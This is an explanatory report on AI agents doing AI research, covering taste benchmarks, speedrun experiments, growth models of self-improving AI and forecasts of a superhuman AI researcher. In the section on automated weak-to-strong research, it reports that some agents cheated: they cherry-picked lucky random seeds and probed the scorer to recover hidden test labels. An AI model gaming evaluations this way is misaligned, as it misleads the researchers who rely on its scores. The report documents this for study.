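More thinking seems to have helped. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 with low reasoning effort, 0.97 with medium and 1.29 with the maximum. Sherburn and Jaffe then made a version that had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort and cost 53 per cent more, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may have had no effect on efficiency.

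This version often wrote down the result it expected and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary version. Cancelling a training run that is going badly frees compute for something better, as would discarding the idea beforehand. But the version that thought more also searched the literature more widely, which may have given it better ideas to begin with. The test shows that thought can partly replace experiments, but not whether the agent used the extra thought to produce ideas or to judge them.

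A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Sherburn and Jaffe asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The simplest guess, that the next score will equal the last one, gives a baseline, and random variation in training limits how accurate any prediction can be. Models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and that limit. Their predictions have improved fairly steadily since 2024, so this skill alone probably doesn't explain why the compute multiplier suddenly began to grow faster.

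Experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Winning without inventing anything

Sherburn and Jaffe also had a model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined published components, and some changed the structure of a component. None of these submissions, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, contained a component invented by a model.

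The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent were combinations and 8 per cent had a modified component. So the result is weak evidence that people are more inventive than models. It shows that nobody needed an invention to do well in 40 hours on one chip, and that the models' progress so far is little evidence of whether they could invent something.

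The tasks are easier than most AI research in other ways. Scoring is accurate and usually takes less than ten minutes, one chip is enough, and the Researcher never has to choose the problem. On four tasks, Sherburn and Jaffe withheld the scoring method, so the model had to work out how to measure progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. The experts had not faced this difficulty, so the lower figure understates how well the model would compare with people who also lacked the scoring method.

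A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. A laboratory could run the model about 30 times for the price of one attempt by an expert.

### Hundreds of five-minute experiments

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that relies on running many experiments, with hardly any judgement. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, then trains the model for about five minutes. If the model's error has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another.

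Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or about one for every 35 experiments. When Karpathy applied them to a larger model, they cut its training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. That is an 11 per cent reduction, or an average of 0.6 per cent for each improvement. Garry's List describes another run in which the agent kept 29 of 276 changes.

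This approach works because the tests are cheap. Seven hundred five-minute experiments take about 58 hours on one chip, which would cost roughly $150 at the price Sherburn and Jaffe used. If each test took a day on a thousand chips, 34 failures would cost too much to justify a gain of 0.6 per cent.

An agent that keeps every change that lowers the error will also keep some that lowered it by luck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists changes of random seed among the improvements the agent found, and one seed beats another only by luck. Testing the changes on a larger model partly guards against this. Karpathy called the improvements real, but not yet novel, ground-breaking research.

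Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger effort of this kind. Two agents worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. In this version, contestants try to reduce the number of training steps and may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights) and a few related settings. In two weeks, the agents carried out about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. They reduced the human record of 2,990 steps to 2,930, or by 2 per cent.

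Prime Intellect later compared newer models from a starting point of 3,290 steps, when the human record stood at 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3,042 after 6.1 days. Fable 5's longer run can't explain the gap, because it had already reached 3,010 within its first 24 hours. Changing the agent program around a model mattered less. Kimi K3 reached 2,974 steps with one program and 2,930 with another.

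### Nine agents on one alignment problem

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they can't fully judge. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a small-scale version of this problem. A weak language model labels training data, with many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

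(strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong one would score 80 with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75 recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared people and AI agents on the task of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The score was the fraction recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings and code, scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The report suggests that producing many ideas might make up for weaker judgment about which ideas are promising, in which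 case the bottleneck would move from having ideas to evaluating them.

The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it always used nine agents. Wen's group did vary the agents' starting points. In the successful run, people had assigned each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

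Wen's group also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments, which worked much worse. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded well founded failed in practice. Agents that chose their ideas as they went could test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment and change course early. These observations come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale, but they agree with the evidence that ideas are hard to judge before anyone tries them.

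Some agents also cheated by training with many random seeds and keeping the one that happened to score best, and some worked out the correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. On tasks the agents had not used to develop it, the best legitimate method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly.

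In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour. In one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception and closed 82 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Six safety researchers proposed methods that closed 20 per cent on average, but they could not see results and try again, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from better ideas and how much from having more than one try. Claude's proposals again varied little. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98 per cent used the same published technique.

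### Using results to choose the next idea

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) compares two ways of using the same number of experiments. Its system turns a model's written ideas into code and runs them. In one condition, GPT-5 wrote up to 240 ideas for training NanoGPT without seeing any results. In the other, it wrote them in rounds of 80, and after the first round it could see how earlier ideas had done and build on the good ones. The second method found clearly better ideas. Both conditions used the same model and generated and tested the same number of ideas, so the gain must have come from learning between rounds.

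Over ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. Opus 4.5 cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record, after a year and a half of public competition, was 2.1 minutes. On a second task, improving a small model's mathematics, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for the best student in a Stanford course.

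Si and colleagues also trained an idea generator on the results using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what scored well. The average idea got better, but the best one did not. At the start, 51 of every 128 ideas for NanoGPT were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. Ideas whose code failed to run scored zero, so the model could raise its average by proposing changes that were easy to program. In the earlier formula for picking the best candidate, training raised the mean, μ, but reduced the spread, σ.

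*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) puts more effort into deciding which idea to test next. The system groups ideas by approach, uses past results to rank the groups and the ideas within them, and divides a fixed budget between promising and neglected directions. On ten tasks it beat the strongest rival system by between 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points on average, and reached that rival's best score up to 3.1 times faster. These gains can't be attributed to the ranking alone, because AIM also checks that the code matches the idea and varies how many experiments run at once. Choi's group also show mathematically that covering more directions helps most when many look plausible but few are good.

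### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for why agents make quick progress and then stall. They compare an agent to a robot picking apples, which works cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Let λ be the share of possible improvements that an agent can find, while people can find all of them. If a laboratory spends x_A on agents and x_H on people, who find improvements at rates r_A and r_H, then:

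share of improvements left = λ × e^(−r_A x_A − r_H x_H) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the easy improvements, which both agents and people can find, and the second covers the hard ones, which only people can find. Suppose agents can find 40 per cent of the improvements and work four times as fast as people per dollar (λ = 0.4, r_A = 1, r_H = 0.25).

| Units spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
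|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 35% | 39% |
| 4 | 39% | 63% |

With a budget of one unit, the agents do slightly better than people. With four, the agents have found nearly all the improvements they can, and people have found far more. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. In this example, a laboratory should spend the first 0.7 units on agents, the point at which another dollar buys as much progress from either, and the rest on people. A stronger model raises λ and brings another burst of easy improvements.

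More attempts by the same agents can't find an improvement beyond their reach, but the model can't predict where that limit is, because it defines an easy improvement as one that agents can find. It also assumes that one discovery never makes another easier, and it omits the cost of experiments, which Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge may be the real bottleneck in AI research.

### What $10,000 bought on NanoGPT

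To test whether agents stall, METR ran six models on the usual version of the speedrun, which measures training time on eight H100 chips. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks much of this spending was wasteful, because the agents had 32 chips available all the time.

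When METR retested the results, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. METR reckons, from interviews and an AI's estimates, that people need roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent speedup, so $10,000 would have bought about 4 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the agents' changes, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

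GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different settings of the same few quantities. One human contributor tried about 30 ideas in three days. One of these, a new form of attention (the part of a language model that relates words to one another), made training 3.1 per cent faster. That example comes from a list of successes, and the contributor started from an earlier record that was probably easier to improve. Still, another contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two people METR interviewed set 25 records between them and had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing.

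Simple ideas had already cut the contest's training time substantially before that. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. Shallow and moderately difficult changes accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper ones for a further factor of about 1.5. Invented changes took about eight times as much work as borrowed ones for each 1 per cent improvement. But borrowed ideas became scarcer. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of those that followed.

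Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent along with a person, and none of the four was deep. That is too few to show a difference from people, whose recent records were often shallow too. One agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which everyone else had missed.

The newest models show less sign of stalling. In TasteVal, 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's. The apple-picking model predicts that the curves for AI agents and human experts will cross, but on the four tasks for which Sherburn and Jaffe plotted results against money, Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of the experts at every budget observed. Better models may be able to find harder improvements. But TasteVal's tasks were new and still had plenty of easy improvements left, whereas people had been working on NanoGPT for nearly two years before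 METR's agents began.

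## How fast AI research could compound

An agent that finds a faster way to train models helps its developer train a better agent, which may find the next improvement sooner. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps and how much harder the next one is to find. Economists' growth models include both effects. More ideas and better judgement enter these models in different places, and the difference matters more as AI makes labour cheaper.

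### Labour, compute and taste

The simplest model has two inputs, research labour L and experimental compute K. Labour is the work, by people or agents, of thinking of ideas and writing code to test them, so a laboratory that produces more ideas has more labour. Better taste raises T, a multiplier on K that equals 1 for an ordinary laboratory.

How much extra labour helps when compute is fixed depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At 0, labour can't replace compute at all. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight. Then:

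pace of progress = 2 × TK × L ÷ (TK + L)

The table shows the pace when K stays at 1.

| | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| T = 2 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| T = 4 | 1.60 | 5.71 | 7.69 | 8.00 |

Starting from taste T = 1 and labour L = 1, when labour is still scarce, doubling either one raises the pace by a third. If taste stays at this ordinary level, no amount of extra labour can more than double the pace. Once labour is abundant, however, doubling taste doubles the pace.

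Taste and labour are harder to separate in practice. Opus 5.0 had a higher compute multiplier in TasteVal when it reasoned more, so a laboratory can use some extra reasoning to raise T.

### How hard is the compute limit?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that larger models may need larger experiments, so a fixed stock of chips would support fewer useful experiments each year. To estimate the elasticity, the paper suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of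 each.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports estimates of about 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution in other industries. Economists usually write the formula with a parameter ρ, where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and the inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ).

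| ρ | Elasticity | Greatest possible speed-up with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | no limit |

The research group Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that AI research would soon run short of compute. Forethought replies that the limit applies to the number of experiments, and that better algorithms allow the same chips to run more of them. A sceptic can answer that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these models grow as algorithms improve. But over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer such experiments have been possible, yet algorithms have kept improving.

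That is good evidence that progress doesn't require experiments near the largest scale. It doesn't rule out that a shortage of them slows progress, because AI companies were also hiring quickly, and the extra researchers may have made up for it.

Forethought also objects that the manufacturing estimates come from adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become more capable as well as more numerous. In a survey it cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher in a company were as good as its best. Part of that gain would come from better taste, which raises the ceiling. The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while AI could change it by a factor of thousands.

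Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. With a thousand times as much labour, progress would be about 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0, a bigger gap than Forethought implies when it says the range makes little difference early on. Forethought puts the chance of a software-driven explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. In such an explosion, better algorithms alone would be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

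### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives taste a larger role. Its AI Futures Model first predicts when AI will automate coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that point in the model, extra coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration must then come mainly from taste.

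The model's main equations are:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, or how much capability a company's methods get out of its training compute. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and experimental compute. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as S rises. If β is 0.5, a company needs about 41 per cent more research effort to keep the same growth rate each time S doubles, because 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41.

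Better software also produces AI with better taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles whenever *effective compute* doubles. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S, so it doubles when S doubles if the chips are fixed. If throughput is also fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Better taste is therefore enough to accelerate progress if m is greater than β, but progress slows down if m is smaller.

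Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of S takes six months.

| | m = 0.6 | m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 11.2 months |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |

When m is 0.6, the times for successive doublings add up to a finite total, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years. Physical limits would prevent that, but they could be far above the efficiency of present AI.

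Crossing the threshold by a small margin makes less difference than the word "explosion" suggests. Both cases in the table give a thousandfold gain, one in about half the time of the other. But if m were as high as 1.5, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and all of them would fit into a year. The tenth would take about nine hours, less time than many of the experiments researchers would need to run, so the equations must stop holding before then.

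### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question without separating taste from other abilities. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

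The return to research is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have AI companies' staff and compute, so the return is about 1. For the last term, a doubling of effective compute has gone with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points, or 6.5 points per unit on the model's natural logarithmic scale. The product exceeds 1 if each ECI point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

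Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. They assume the older model gave researchers no speed-up. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold over the whole period would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

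This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only part of research effort. If it accounted for half, making it four times as productive would only double the total, adding about 4 per cent a point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight, it would be about 17 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

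Even if progress passes the threshold, it can slow down again. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, total efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. AI might also improve quickly at finding better algorithms but much more slowly at other work, so the acceleration could have little effect on the rest of the economy.

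### What TasteVal's trend adds

Both models need an estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, and forecasters had to guess it before TasteVal. Sherburn and Jaffe found that the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 before. They put the new figure into each model as an illustration, not a forecast.

In the AI Futures Model, it replaced the value of about 8 points implied by the August 2026 settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters.

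| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceleration from taste alone | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date for superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of a taste-only acceleration was initially close to half, so these simulations lay on both sides of the threshold and a moderate change could move many of them over it. Cunningham and colleagues equate each doubling of effective compute with 4.5 ECI points. At that rate, m is about 0.56 if taste doubles every 8 points and about 1 if it doubles every 4.6 points.

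The calculation assumes that the recent trend will continue, and that taste improves as fast in a company's real research as in 40-hour tasks on one chip. It also assumes that parts of taste the benchmark doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. The trend is also uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original value, so the true value could be the same as his.

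In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, taste provides a second way for AI to help research. More capable AI makes each dollar spent on AI researchers go further, and better taste does the same for each dollar spent on experiments. If AI directs all the experiments:

extra effort per ECI point = 0.151 × share spent on experiments + γ × share spent on AI researchers

The figure 0.151 comes from TasteVal's 4.6 points per doubling. γ measures how much one ECI point improves an AI researcher, compared with running more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3, and the examples use 0.2.

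| Spent on human researchers | Spent on experiments | Spent on AI researchers | Extra effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a half | a half | 17.6% |
| none | four fifths | a fifth | 16.1% |
| a third | a third | a third | 11.7% |

Only the first two laboratories pass the threshold of 15.4 per cent. Even with γ at 0.3, the third would reach only 15.0 per cent. Without the contribution from taste, the first would reach 10 per cent. So better taste could make progress self-sustaining in a fully automated laboratory, but human researchers' share of spending also matters. In a 2024 estimate, researchers' pay was around a third of the cost of training leading models, a share closer to the third laboratory's than to those of the other two.

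### Reasons taste might improve more slowly

Researchers develop taste largely from experiments, their own or other people's. If AI does too, experimental compute also limits progress by limiting how much experience AI can learn from. Taste can also become outdated. Lenat's program AM became less productive when it reached numbers, because its rules were about sets. Similarly, a judge trained on this year's training methods may be a poor guide to next year's. Old experience becomes less useful more quickly as research speeds up, so m could fall just as progress began to accelerate.

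How serious this is depends on how well judgement about ideas generalises. The system trained by Wen's group needed thousands of past results to judge ideas better than chance, which suggests judgement requires specific experience. But what it learned worked on newer ideas too, so the experience remained useful for at least a while. AI has an advantage over people here, because a company can train one model on the results of every experiment it has run.

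The political science study by Hall and Myers suggests that choosing problems may also improve more slowly than designing experiments. Suppose experimental design and problem choice contribute equally to taste, and design doubles every 4.6 ECI points while problem choice doubles only every 15.7, the rate for design before December 2025. Overall taste would double about every 7 points, close to what Kokotajlo had assumed without TasteVal.

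Ideas also get harder to find, as both models assume, so a single improvement in AI's usefulness can't keep progress fast for long. If β were 0.5 and AI doubled research effort once and then stopped improving, progress would fall back to its original pace by the time software was four times as efficient. Agents may run out of improvements sooner than people do, as in the apple-picking model. AI models have also succeeded in TasteVal without inventing anything, so the trend in the compute multiplier may not continue once progress depends on inventions.

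Some ideas help only with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models, at a factor of about 2.5 a year compared with 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop raising capability if training compute stopped growing. Research taste could then keep improving without producing more capable models.

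### What the companies measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a change in how they rate work could appear as a change in Claude's share. The figure also doesn't show how much faster research went, since AI could lead a quarter of the projects without finishing them sooner than people would.

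Output is easier to count but harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic report, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in which the code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate what such a rise implies for researchers' overall speed, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion. This estimate is difficult because research also includes work other than coding. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time, and each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if AI then cut coding time to zero, researchers could finish only twice as many projects. An eightfold rise in code would mean that AI had also sped up the other work, or that much of the new code was less valuable than the old.

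OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much compute the company is willing to devote to AI labour, but not what it got in return. The share presumably started very small, since it can't exceed 100 per cent.

In one of Anthropic's measurements, Favaro and Clark compared decisions that human researchers and Claude made during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Like TasteVal, the comparison indicates that the leading models have caught up with people at some research decisions, but it doesn't show how much compute the better decisions save.

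### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The most direct outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, the comparison period given in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

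The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Progress may also be faster on well-defined tasks than on the rest of a researcher's work.

How much of the acceleration is due to AI is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The argument assumes that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the pace. If research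 compute also doubled, AI would only have to double labour, and would account for 55 per cent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. METR's point about training compute doesn't answer this argument, because most research compute goes into experiments, not into training the models that companies release.

The dispute matters because Anthropic did not hold its staff or compute fixed. A doubling of its pace therefore shows that AI is helping a great deal, but it does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

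### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had written that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier, but they changed them sharply three months later, after METR's assessment. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's earliest, had previously given a 50 per cent chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

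The new forecast starts from METR's two estimates. On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and this is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Several methods then give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
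| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

The agreement among the four dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because the first two methods both use METR's estimate and the last two both use self-reports from Anthropic's models or AI researchers. The first method's date also depends on how quickly the speed-up grew. It moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

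Under Kokotajlo's August settings, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4 per cent chance, and under the other forecasters' settings it had even less. The group takes this as a sign that its model was wrong, and it may be right, but a result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to suspect the measurement. If the true increase in pace was 1.4, which was METR's figure when it included other companies' models, 80 per cent of it on the same scale would be a speed-up of only 1.3.

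Other forecasters disagree about how much time is left. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others doubt the shorter forecasts.
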